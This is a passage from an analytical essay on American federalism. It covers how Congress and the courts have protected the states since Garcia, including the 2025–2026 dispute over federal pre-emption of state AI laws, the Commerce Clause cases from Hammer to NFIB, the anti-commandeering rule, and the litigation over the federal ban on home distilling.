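Rehnquist also predicted that the principle would win back a majority in time. The Center for the Study of Federalism's entry, *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985)*, treats the prediction as soon fulfilled. He was about half right, because later majorities revived some limits on federal power but have not restored the immunity for traditional functions.

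### Congress and the Court after 1985

The states and cities had lost less legal protection than the dissents suggest. According to Louk, the Supreme Court had never used *National League of Cities* to strike down another federal law. But lower courts had applied it more generously. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Reflections on Garcia and Its Implications for Federalism* (1986), a staff study for a body of national, state and local representatives, estimated that the decision would cost state and local governments $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

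State and local governments took the problem to Congress, as Blackmun had said they should. Nine months after the decision, the President signed amendments that let them give employees an hour and a half off for each hour of overtime instead of overtime pay. The national associations of cities and counties had negotiated the terms with organised labour. The requirement to pay in cash had been one of the complaints in *National League of Cities*, so the associations won from Congress much of the flexibility they had first sought from judges. Workers still received a premium for overtime, a compromise that a court ruling on immunity would not have produced.

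Staff of the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations noted the irony that critics of *Garcia* had quickly supplied evidence for it. Some critics worried that officials who had solved their budget problem would lose interest in the constitutional one. The episode is good evidence that states and cities can defend their budgets in Congress. It provides little evidence about the limits of federal power, because the bargain concerned how to compensate workers and didn't change the authority over state payrolls that *Garcia* had upheld.

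The Court returned to the "possible failings" of politics in *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988). Congress had made the interest on long-term state bonds taxable unless the state issued them in registered form, which records who owns them. South Carolina argued that Congress had acted on poor information. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that courts should not second-guess Congress on such grounds. *Garcia* had left open whether courts might intervene if the political process had extraordinary defects, but South Carolina had not shown that it had been denied a part in that process, or singled out and left politically isolated. The decision showed states roughly what they would have to prove, and that they would rarely succeed.

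*Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991) gave the states more practical help. Missouri required its judges to retire at 70, and some of them sued under the federal law against age discrimination. O'Connor, this time writing for the majority, avoided deciding whether Congress could override Missouri's rule. She held that Congress must make its intent to override a rule like this unmistakably clear, and that it had not done so. She reasoned that courts had to be certain Congress meant to intrude, because *Garcia* had left the states' protection mainly to politics.

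Her rule helps the political process protect the states, as Wechsler expected it to. A bill's sponsor cannot use vague language to hide an intrusion from the states' representatives and leave a court to find it later. But if Congress is explicit, the rule gives the states no further protection.

The Court has not overruled *Garcia*, and federal wage law still covers most state and local employees. Later majorities have protected the states in other ways. Louk argues that they learned from the failure of the 1976 test and turned to violations that judges can identify more easily, such as a federal order that commandeers state officials or a coercive funding threat. State sovereign immunity has also weakened enforcement of the wage law. Under *Alden v. Maine* (1999), state employees cannot sue their state for unpaid overtime without its consent. The federal government can still sue the state,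 and cities do not have this immunity.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court explained that the anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in and treats them equally. Blackmun had drafted a similar rule in 1984 but left it out.

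## Do national politicians defend the states when it costs them something?

Most of Justice Blackmun's evidence in *Garcia* concerned money that Congress had given the states and burdens it had spared them. Members of Congress risked little by casting those votes. A harder test is a bill that takes a decision away from the state but that a member's voters like or the member's party has promised.

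### Voters and federalism

In 1990 Congress banned guns near schools as part of a larger crime bill, which the House approved by 313 votes to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the ban five years later in *Lopez*. By then more than forty states had similar bans, and Baker points out that nobody had shown them to be ineffective. A member of Congress who thought the federal ban redundant had little to gain by saying so. Baker thinks members probably wanted a share of the credit for tackling an uncontroversial problem.

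The law professors John McGinnis and Ilya Somin argue that voters give members no reason to behave differently. One vote almost never decides an election, so few people bother to learn how the Constitution divides power, and each can rely on others to keep watch. In a passage that Robert Mikos quotes in *The Populist Safeguards of Federalism* (2007), they call federalism "abstract and complicated" compared with subjects such as drugs and education. They deduce this part of their case from voters' incentives, so it needs some evidence about how people behave.

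In *The Federalism-Rights Nexus* (2002), law professor Neal Devins looks for signs that Congress cared about federalism for its own sake, at a time when the Supreme Court had struck down 29 federal statutes in seven years. *Lopez* was the first ruling in about sixty years to hold that a statute exceeded the commerce power, yet members of Congress mentioned its effect as a precedent only sixteen times in the *Congressional Record* over the next seven years. At confirmation hearings, senators asked Sandra Day O'Connor and David Souter four questions each about federalism, Clarence Thomas two and Stephen Breyer one. Gallup polled the public on the Court's rulings about abortion, assisted suicide and school prayer, but on none of its federalism rulings.

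Devins admits that these measures are rough, and members may have stayed silent for several reasons. Many of the rulings left Congress another way to reach the same end, and some members agreed with them. The silence is also evidence against the common view that Congress is greedy for power, since members hardly complained when the Court took power from it. They seem to have cared about as little for the national government's authority as for the states'.

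Mikos denies that voters are so indifferent. In polls he cites, about 80 per cent of respondents wanted state or local governments to control education and crime policy, while 61 per cent wanted the national government to handle economic development. He adds that people may like a proposed federal law but distrust the federal officials who would carry it out, or fear that it will lead to others they would dislike.

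His best case is the proposed constitutional amendment to ban same-sex marriage. Its supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and they got 48 in 2004 and 49 in 2006. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for President in 2004, said he personally opposed same-sex marriage but that the question belonged to the states. Some politicians no doubt made this argument to avoid a fight over marriage itself, but it would have been little help to them if no voters had accepted it.

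But an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses, so a minority could have stopped it anyway. The pollsters also did not ask anyone to give up a policy they wanted in order to leave the subject to the states. I conclude from this evidence only that some voters resist federal laws on principle and may matter when a vote is close.

### Some states against others

Wechsler and the *Garcia* majority tended to treat the states as a group with one opponent, the national government. Baker uses the term "vertical" aggrandizement for cases where the federal government gains power and all the states lose it. She thinks there is also a "horizontal" kind, in which some states use Congress to impose their preferences on others.

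She uses the drinking age as an example. Suppose most states already set it at 21. Their representatives lose nothing by voting to withhold highway money from any state with a lower age. A state that lets people drink at 18 must then either give up the money or raise its drinking age and lose any business the lower age attracts. Whichever it chooses, the other states will rarely be worse off and may gain. Congress passed a law of this type in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

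Moral disapproval can be enough to make national politicians impose a rule on the states. When Utah, Oklahoma, Arizona and New Mexico joined the Union, Congress made them ban polygamy forever in their constitutions. Competition between states is another motive. Politicians from a state with restrictive family laws may worry that employers will prefer a more tolerant neighbour, and may want a national rule that binds both states.

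Baker argues that such laws often do more harm than good. The last state that permits what people with unusual preferences want may matter far more to them than making the fiftieth state conform matters to everyone else. She concedes that nobody can currently measure this, and that a national rule is sometimes better, for instance when states compete for industry by tolerating pollution.

The objection is serious for Wechsler because it starts from his own premise that senators listen to their states. Since they do, a majority of states gets its way, and equal votes in the Senate do not help an outnumbered state.

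Mikos, who again gives the best answer, doubts that these majorities are easy to assemble. Voters in thirty states may agree that something should be illegal but disagree about the details, and a bill's opponents have several chances to block it. This argument is persuasive for a ban that must pass on its own, but less persuasive for a condition attached to a highway or budget bill, which members have other reasons to vote for.

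In 2001, Baker also expected both main parties to court the voter in the middle, so that neither would defend an outlying state. The parties have since moved apart, and one of them may now be willing to defend such a state.

### A bargain over radioactive waste

State officials do not always want to keep their power. McGinnis and Somin compare them to firms in a competitive market. States that compete for residents and businesses have to offer good services at a tolerable price. A federal rule that binds every state can relieve officials of that pressure, as a cartel does for its members. Officials may also welcome a federal rule because it gives them someone else to blame.

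*New York v. United States* (1992) is the best-known example. In the early 1980s only Nevada, South Carolina and Washington had working sites for low-level radioactive waste, which comes from hospitals and laboratories as well as power plants, and they no longer wanted to take other states' waste. The National Governors' Association proposed a compromise, and Congress enacted much of it in 1985. The three states would accept outside waste for seven more years while the others arranged for sites of their own. A state that had not done so by 1996 would have to take ownership of its producers' waste if the producers asked.

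New York's officials had supported the bill. The state used the extra years of access and chose possible sites in two counties, where residents protested fiercely. In 1990 the state and both counties sued. The Supreme Court struck down the ownership rule six to three, because the rule made the state choose between legislating as Congress directed and taking over the waste.

The federal government argued that New York had little ground to object to a bargain it had joined. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that state officials cannot consent to expanding Congress's powers, because the Constitution divides power to protect individuals. She also saw that officials at both levels might like the arrangement because it helped them avoid blame for choosing which community would get the waste. Federal officials could order the states to choose, and state officials could say that Congress had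 forced them to.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, defended the bargain because the states had worked it out among themselves and asked Congress to approve it, and New York was backing out after other states had kept their side. If limits on federal power exist for the benefit of state governments, it is hard to see what was wrong with the deal. A resident near one of the proposed sites had more reason to object, since each level of government could blame the other. Whether the limits protect states or residents, politics could not have exposed the violation in 1985, because the officials best placed to complain had helped design the deal.

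### Mandates without money

State officials fight when Congress makes them pay. In the early 1990s they campaigned against unfunded mandates, federal requirements that come without the money to meet them. Congress responded with the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, whose final version passed the House 394 to 28 and the Senate 91 to 9. The Congressional Budget Office must now estimate the cost of significant mandates in bills that reach the floor. If a bill would cost state and local governments more than $50 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and does not provide the money, any member can object to considering it, but a simple majority can override the objection.

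The Act's measured effect is modest. In 2004 Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that only 5 of the 377 statutes enacted in 2001 and 2002 contained mandates on governments or businesses above the Act's thresholds. Perhaps the Act had deterred other mandates. But the agency also counted at least 43 statutes whose costs the people paying them might well call unfunded mandates, although the Act did not. The Act leaves out most conditions attached to federal grants, for example.

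The Act also did not stop Congress from raising the minimum wage in 1996, for state and local employees as well as private ones, at a cost above the threshold. A majority that wants a mandate can still pass one, though its members have to vote with a cost figure in front of them. Because the procedure depends on cost, it does little about a law that takes a decision away from the states at little expense to them. The Act therefore protects states' budgets better than their authority, as the overtime amendments of 1985 did.

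### Party loyalty

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that Madison was wrong to expect members of Congress to defend their institution against the President. Once parties had formed, members of the President's party had more to gain from his success than from defending Congress. The two branches therefore check each other less when one party controls both.

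Levinson and Pildes were writing about the branches of the national government, but their reasoning extends to senators and their states. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, states would lose all their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless they extended it to more people. The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 39 in December 2009. Every Democratic senator voted for it, and every Republican who voted opposed it. Florida's two senators split by party, although both represented a state that could lose its funding.

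As Bulman-Pozen argues, party loyalty can also work in favour of states run by the party out of power in Washington. Florida led a lawsuit against the Affordable Care Act that 25 other states joined, nearly all through Republican officials. Because control of Washington changes hands, some group of states is usually in opposition and ready to object.

This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will object, but it relies on a defence of the states outside Congress. The 26 states had lost the vote and had to ask a court for relief. They also chose their disputes along party lines. R. Shep Melnick observed in *The Federal Safeguards of Politics* (2005) that Republicans, once the main defenders of federalism, now seemed to favour a national definition of marriage and national education standards. Democrats were rediscovering the states' virtues, but he suspected they would forget them again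 if they regained power in Washington.

### The fight over state AI laws

A dispute over state AI laws that began in 2025 bears on all of these arguments. California, Colorado, Texas, Utah and other states have passed laws on how private companies develop or use AI. The industry complains that the rules differ from state to state. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have sought federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law.

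In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas sponsored a Senate version that would have taken federal funding from states that enforced theirs. Alan Butler, an opponent of pre-emption, recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (2025) that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed an amendment to remove the Senate version. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

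Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House at the time, so party loyalty does not always decide the vote. But the margin exaggerates the resistance. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and by September he was saying that the idea was "not at all dead". Blackburn, too, was open to pre-emption in some circumstances. When the White House asked Congress for it again in March 2026, she called the proposal a roadmap and welcomed the discussion, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). By then she had introduced her own AI bill.

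House Republican leaders next tried to put a ban on state AI regulation in the annual defence bill. Theodore Bunker, in *State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Allow Local AI Regulations* (2025), reported that more than 200 state legislators from both parties had signed a letter against it. They objected to losing existing protections and to Congress cutting off debate in their statehouses. This was about as close as the dispute came to Madison's picture of state politicians guarding their institutions. Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) that the attempt failed.

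Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws, but in May 2026 the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described that work as stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

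Pressure of this kind may work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department's challenge is hard to reconcile with a June report, the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, which found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. Colorado might also have narrowed its law without this pressure, since governors had already blocked some broad AI bills as too hard on the industry.

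Mikos predicted that the public would protect the states least against federal agencies. Supporters of pre-emption in Congress need a majority in each house, whereas a President can issue an order alone. Despite the order, state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, the Associated Press found.

Congress meanwhile considered narrower forms of pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers only developers of very large models. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*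 (2026) explains.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By early December, Congress had enacted no law pre-empting state AI regulation.

The President and his allies had therefore failed for a year and a half to get a statute they badly wanted, which is evidence that Congress does not displace state law lightly. But voters paid far more attention to this subject than they do to most transfers of power to Washington. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

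The main dispute was also about whether Congress *should* displace state laws. Critics of the executive order and the Commission's statement said that a President or an agency lacked the authority to pre-empt state laws, which leaves room for Congress to do so. Members of Congress never had to choose between a popular AI bill and a limit on their own enumerated powers, so we cannot infer from this episode which they would have chosen.

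Trahan's revision would also create a version of Baker's horizontal problem. A state with strict AI rules could keep them, but a state that wanted weaker rules or none would lose that choice. Members from the strict states would give up little by voting for it.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, told a panel in December that the national government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states should keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, as Kate Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He argues from which government ought to handle each subject, but he has no vote in Congress.

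## Have courts done better at holding the limits?

Members of Congress protect state budgets fairly well, but they rarely object when a popular law exceeds the listed federal powers. This is a reason to rely on courts only if judges have a better record. The law professor Jesse Choper thought judges' record was so poor that they should stay out of these disputes.

### Choper's case for keeping courts out

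In *Judicial Review and the National Political Process* (1980), Choper proposed that the Supreme Court stop deciding claims that Congress had exceeded its powers at the states' expense, as well as disputes between Congress and the President. The Court would still protect individual rights, keep states from encroaching on national powers, and defend the courts against the other branches.

The historian Michael Les Benedict, in *To Secure These Rights* (1981), identifies three reasons behind Choper's proposal about the states. First, judges had generally upheld federal power since the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, so the states would lose little. Second, state interests already had ample protection in Congress and the executive. Third, a dispute over which government may restrict a person matters less than a claim that no government may. Choper believed the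 Court had limited political capital and should save it for people who could not protect themselves in politics.

Choper (1996), in *Did Last Term Reveal "A Revolutionary States' Rights Movement"?*, put more weight on judges' competence. He thought these cases depend on a practical question, whether a problem needs a national solution, and that judges are no better than Congress at answering it. He thought history had shown them to be worse.

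Benedict replied that judges' support for federal power had risen and fallen before and could do so again, as *Lopez* showed fourteen years later. He also accused Choper of confusing a state's rights with its interests. Congress might weigh every state's interests carefully and still vote to send the whole country's nuclear waste to one state, but a right should protect its holder even from the result of a fair vote. Benedict also worried that if the people amended the Constitution to take a subject away from Congress, no court could enforce the change under Choper's plan. Choper might answer that a majority large enough to pass an amendment could also hold Congress to it, but that majority may not last as long as the amendment.

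### Replies from the text and from individual rights

Saikrishna Prakash and John Yoo argue in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Federalism Theories* that judicial review is a duty, which courts cannot drop even if some other safeguard seems to work. They find nothing in the Constitution's text, structure or original understanding that lets courts exclude a whole subject from review.

Kramer disputes the history. He had earlier read the ratification debates differently, but later concluded that the founders expected judges to restrain the states and protect individual rights, and had not authorised them to review the scope of federal powers.

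The Court's own practice also fits poorly with Prakash and Yoo's argument. It has long refused to enforce the clause that guarantees each state a republican form of government, and in 2019 it held that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Prakash and Yoo could call those refusals mistakes, but a duty to decide a case does not determine how closely a judge should question Congress. A court that always deferred to Congress would still perform that duty, though it would enforce no limit. Marshall wrote in *McCulloch* that long government practice should carry considerable weight in doubtful cases about the division of power, where the great principles of liberty are not at stake. The argument from text is therefore stronger against Choper's plan to close the courts than against Wechsler's advice to hesitate.

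Baker and Young (2001), in *Federalism and the Double Standard of Judicial Review*, compare how the Court treats federalism with how it treats individual rights. After 1937 the Court examined laws on speech, privacy and equality closely but almost always deferred to legislatures on economic regulation. It treated federalism like economic regulation. Baker and Young trace this double standard to beliefs about what judges are competent to decide, where politics makes judicial review unnecessary, and which values matter most.

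Baker and Young argue that the doubts about judges' competence would apply equally to individual rights. The text of the First Amendment does not distinguish commercial from political speech, or a ban on an opinion from a rule about the time and place of a march. Judges worked out those distinctions, and they built the right to privacy on even less text. If vague wording and untidy doctrine disqualify judges from federalism cases, judges should stop enforcing these rights too. Baker and Young also deny that federalism matters less than individual rights, because they think limits on national power exist to protect individuals.

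Several justices questioned the Court's role even as it was restoring the limits. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Lopez*, compared the ruling to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a state limit on bakers' working hours. He thought judges in that period had second-guessed legislatures' economic choices under both the Due Process Clause and the Commerce Clause, and that the Court was about to do so again. Justices Anthony Kennedy and O'Connor joined the *Lopez* majority but wrote that the political judgment in such cases "leaves our institutional capacity to intervene more in doubt" than in cases about rights. Calabresi (1995) replies in *A Government of Limited and Enumerated Powers* that Commerce Clause cases raise no harder questions than the Court regularly faces under the Bill of Rights.

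Baker and Young seem right that vague text alone cannot justify the double standard. Choper can still argue that states, unlike unpopular individuals, are well represented in national politics. But this argument is weak when the question is whether Congress has a power at all, because the objector is often a private citizen with no more political influence than someone claiming a right.

### Child labour and home-grown wheat

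Before 1937 the Court relied mainly on two distinctions. It separated commerce from production, leaving mining, farming and manufacturing to the states. It also let Congress regulate local activities with a "direct" effect on interstate commerce but not those with an "indirect" one.

The child labour cases show that judges could enforce such a limit. After the Court struck down the first federal ban in *Hammer* by five votes to four, Congress put a 10 per cent tax on the profits of firms that employed children. The Court struck that down too, by eight to one, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment, which too few states ratified. For about two decades, the Court kept Congress from enforcing a policy it had enacted twice, so children went on working in factories wherever state law allowed it.

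But the Court did not apply its distinctions evenly. In *Champion v. Ames* (1903), it had voted five to four to let Congress ban the interstate transport of lottery tickets, even though the ban's aim was to discourage gambling. The *Hammer* majority explained that lottery tickets, unlike factory goods, were harmful in themselves, but the Commerce Clause does not make that distinction.

In 1935 and 1936 the Court used these limits to strike down central parts of the New Deal. Roosevelt won re-election in a landslide and in February 1937 asked Congress to let him add up to six justices. That April the Court voted five to four to uphold the National Labor Relations Act in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, accepting that a strike at a steel plant could disrupt interstate commerce.

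Swindler (1963) places the turning point two weeks earlier, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. He finds it ironic that a decision upholding a *state's* minimum wage for women began a rapid series of rulings in favour of national power. Roosevelt's threat cannot explain that decision, because the justices had voted privately before he announced his plan, but it may have influenced the labour decision. Congress never passed the plan, but retirements soon let Roosevelt change the Court's membership.

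In *Darby* (1941), the new Court unanimously held that Congress could keep goods out of interstate commerce whatever its motive, and could regulate local production that affected that commerce. It called the Tenth Amendment a "truism" that added no limit of its own.

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), also unanimous, went further. A federal programme to support wheat prices allowed Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to plant 11.1 acres. He planted 23, intending to use much of the crop on his own farm, and officials fined him $117.11. His wheat alone made no difference to the national market, but the Court considered it together with the wheat of every farmer in his position. Farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, so together they affect the price. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Can't Ban Home Distilling for Home Consumption* gives the resulting test: Congress may regulate a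 local activity if all instances of it, taken together, have a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce.

These cases secured the federal minimum wage and farm quotas, and in 1964 the Court used the same reasoning to uphold a ban on racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. Few judges would now want to put those laws at risk. Calabresi proposes leaving settled programmes alone and strictly reviewing only new statutes. That would protect the people who rely on the old laws, but it would also reward Congress for overstepping early.

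### The return of limits in 1995

*Lopez* ended almost six decades of deference to Congress on the scope of the commerce power, by five votes to four.

Chief Justice Rehnquist sorted the Court's precedents into three groups, which allowed Congress to regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads; to protect people, goods and vehicles moving in that commerce; and to regulate activities that substantially affect it. Only the third might cover a gun near a school. The government argued that guns lead to crime, which raises insurance costs and disrupts education, and that poor education harms the economy. Rehnquist replied that he could hardly think of anything Congress could not regulate on that reasoning. The gun ban failed because it dealt with a noneconomic activity and did not require prosecutors to prove any link with interstate commerce.

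Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to go back much further and confine commerce to buying, selling, bartering and the transport that goes with them. No other justice joined his opinion.

Choper called the decision, which overturned the conviction of Lopez, a student, "very narrow". He thought Congress could pass the ban again either with findings about the economic effects of guns in schools or with a requirement that prosecutors prove a link with interstate commerce in each case. He noted that prosecutors could easily prove this link because, as he understood it, nearly all American guns came from two states. Even in Lopez's case, a federal agent had been ready to testify that the gun came from outside Texas. Congress added a short clause requiring proof of the link in 1996, and the ban is still federal law.

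*Lopez* also encouraged other defendants to challenge federal charges. Lower courts issued more than three dozen opinions on its reach within three months. In one case that Choper describes, a federal appeals court threw out an arson conviction because the burned house's only link with interstate commerce was its natural gas supply. Choper expected the Supreme Court to disagree, but in *Jones v. United States* (2000), the justices unanimously read the arson statute as not covering an ordinary private home, partly to avoid deciding whether Congress had the power to go that far. *Lopez* therefore restrained federal law somewhat more than the number of statutes struck down suggests.

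The same five-to-four majority decided *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Congress had let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, and had compiled extensive evidence that such violence harmed the economy. The majority held that Congress could not regulate noneconomic violent crime solely because of its combined economic effects. Congressional findings were therefore no longer enough, which closed the first of Choper's two routes. Victims lost this federal remedy, but the rest of the Violence Against Women Act remained in force.

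Thirty-six states had asked the Court to uphold that remedy, and only one had opposed it. This was border policing in Da Silva's sense, because the Court enforced a limit that most states did not want enforced. National politicians would probably never have enforced it. Whether the result was good depends on whom the limit is meant to benefit. If it is meant to benefit the states, the Court protected them from a remedy that most of them supported.

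The Court then moved back towards *Wickard*. California allowed seriously ill people to grow marijuana for their own use, but federal law banned it. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the justices ruled six to three that the federal ban still applied. Justice John Paul Stevens classed growing marijuana as economic activity because the drug had a national market, though an illegal one. He added that judges need only ask whether Congress had a rational basis to think that home-grown marijuana, taken together, affected that market. Kennedy and Justice Antonin Scalia, both in the *Lopez* majority, voted for the government.

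No federal law changed as a result. In dissent, O'Connor pointed out that the ruling gave Congress an incentive to legislate broadly. The Court had struck down a narrow ban on guns near schools but upheld a ban on home-grown marijuana as part of a comprehensive drug law. A limit that Congress can avoid by regulating more is poorly suited to keeping its powers few.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, five justices set a different limit on the commerce power. They held that Congress may regulate people who engage in commerce but may not compel others to begin, so the power could not justify compulsory health insurance. The Court nevertheless upheld the requirement as a tax, five to four, so the commerce holding left the statute unchanged. Congress later cut the tax to zero, which put the requirement's legal basis in doubt. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Court ruled seven to two that the challengers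 could not sue, because a requirement without a penalty did them no legal injury. A law that may exceed the enumerated powers can therefore remain in place if it harms nobody enough to give them standing to sue.

Another part of *NFIB* had more effect. Seven justices held that Congress could not threaten to withhold states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the programme. Expansion became optional, and states including Texas and Florida declined it. But this limit concerns how Congress may pressure state governments, and Congress could still have provided the same coverage through a federal agency.

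Since 1937, the Court has struck down only two laws on private conduct as beyond the commerce power, and Congress passed one of them again with a small change. Some members of Congress may have dropped or narrowed other bills because of these rulings, but bills that were never introduced are hard to count.

### Orders to the states

The Court has had more success with the anti-commandeering rule, which it first used to strike down a federal law in *New York v. United States*. Choper expected the justices to extend the rule and advised readers to watch a pending challenge to the Brady Act, a 1993 gun-control law. The Act required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready.

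Two sheriffs won that challenge in *Printz v. United States* (1997), by five votes to four. Scalia applied the rule to orders to state and local officers, and held that no federal interest could justify such an order. He conceded that no text in the Constitution addressed the precise question. The practical effect was small, because many police departments continued the checks voluntarily and the federal system took over in 1998.

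*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to a federal law that prohibited most states from authorising sports betting. Lower courts had twice upheld the law against New Jersey because it only told states what not to do. Seven justices saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. A majority struck down the whole statute, and more than thirty states have since legalised sports betting. The decision led to a larger change than *Lopez* and *Morrison* did together, though Congress could still ban sports betting directly.

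Judges seem to enforce a rule about the form of an order better than a boundary between subjects. They can usually tell from a statute whether it gives a state an order, but whether an activity counts as "economic" depends on how broadly one describes it. Eating bread made from one's own wheat is as noneconomic as possessing a gun if one ignores the market for wheat. The votes fit this pattern, since the same five justices made up the majority in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, while in *Murphy* Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan joined colleagues with whom they often disagreed.

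Besides being clear, the rule leaves Congress other ways to reach its goal, which may also help explain its success. If the Court strikes down a law for commandeering the states, Congress can still pay them to cooperate, use federal staff or regulate private people directly. A ruling that a subject lies outside Congress's powers would leave only the option of paying the states. Justices may find it easier to agree on the less restrictive limit, but this record cannot show how much of their agreement is due to that.

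The rule protects state governments without shortening the list of federal powers. But it can help individuals indirectly, as with marijuana. The federal government won *Raich*, yet Congress cannot order California's police to enforce the federal ban. States can lift their own penalties, and the federal government has too few agents to replace local police. According to the National Law Review's *At a Stand“still”* (2026), prosecutors' priorities and congressional spending limits have further restrained federal enforcement. Many people therefore openly do what Congress may forbid under *Raich*, but they are free to do so only while federal officials hold back.

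### A national court without an army

Some people doubt whether the Supreme Court can ever reliably check the national government, because it belongs to that government and national politicians choose its members. The New Deal supports their doubt. When the Court decided *Wickard*, Roosevelt had appointed six of the eight sitting justices and promoted a seventh to Chief Justice. A President who wins enough elections can usually expect a Court that accepts his view of federal power.

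Benedict's history complicates this picture. Marshall's Court favoured national power, its successors later in the nineteenth century protected the states more, and the balance shifted several more times in the twentieth. A Court that simply served the national government would not have shifted like this. Benedict also attributes the long-term growth of federal power to the economy and institutions becoming national, which would have put pressure on any umpire.

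The appointment process may also screen justices less for their views on federalism than for their views on other subjects, since Devins found that senators asked few questions about it. Still, justices tend to share the outlook of the party that chose them. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the *Lopez* majority, but also two of the four dissenters.

Calabresi expects the Court to err on the side of doing "far too little" and sees no danger that it will cripple the national government. That prediction fits the years since 1937 well, but fits 1935 and 1936 less well. In those two years the Court blocked much of the government's response to the Depression, and the attempt to enlarge the Court followed.

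The episode also bears on Choper's fear that these cases use up the Court's authority. *Benign Partisanship* reports a related argument by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The Court had defended the border between state and federal power with formal rules, so any departure from them looked political, and critics accused it of partisanship after several of its changes of course. But the muted reaction to the rulings of the 1990s suggests that striking down a minor law does little damage to the Court's authority. The damage is greater when a ruling threatens something a national majority badly wants, which is when a limit on power matters most.

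The other doubt is Hamilton's point that courts depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. This is less serious for enumerated powers than for many other questions, because a court can often enforce a limit on Congress just by refusing to apply the law. Federal prosecutors, for example, could not imprison Lopez unless judges upheld his conviction. To desegregate schools in the 1950s, however, judges needed officials to act, and in Little Rock the President sent troops.

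Refusal is less effective when the government can act before going to court. Federal agents destroyed a patient's six marijuana plants before *Raich* was filed. A court that rules against federal spending also needs officials to stop the payments. But Congress has had little need to defy the Court's rulings on enumerated powers, because it could often redraft the law or rely on another power.

Courts may also be useful as a place to complain. Francis, in *Litigation as a Political Safeguard of Federalism*, argues that scholars pay too much attention to judgments and too little to the lawsuits behind them. A lawsuit makes governments oppose each other in public and can show which of them is responsible for a policy. It may also overcome the incentives that keep them from confronting each other. Francis presents these effects as possible, not proven. If he is right, Choper's plan would remove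 a political safeguard along with a judicial one. Private parties brought or defended most of the commerce cases above without needing a state government to agree with them.

### Making whisky at home

The next major test came from people who want to make spirits as a hobby. During the Civil War, Congress raised the tax on spirits from 20 cents a gallon in 1862 to $2 in 1865, and a congressional report estimated that at least seven-eighths of spirits went untaxed. Congress responded with stricter enforcement, including a ban on distilling at home. Breaking the current ban can bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, even for someone who offers to pay the tax.

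In April 2026 two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban. On 10 April the Fifth Circuit struck it down in *McNutt v. Department of Justice*. As 600 Camp's *Have a Drink* (2026) explains, the judges held that the ban was not "plainly adapted" to the power to tax, because it prevented people from making the product that Congress wanted to tax. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban on 21 April, in a case brought by John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner. It reasoned that Congress could restrict distilling to places where inspectors can check that the owners pay the tax.

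Both readings are plausible. The ban probably makes tax evasion harder, since inspectors cannot easily watch private kitchens. But if Congress may ban any activity that would be hard to tax, the power to tax would reach much of domestic life. The challengers' lawyers warn that this power could cover cooking, gardening and remote work at home (Kunzelman 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*).

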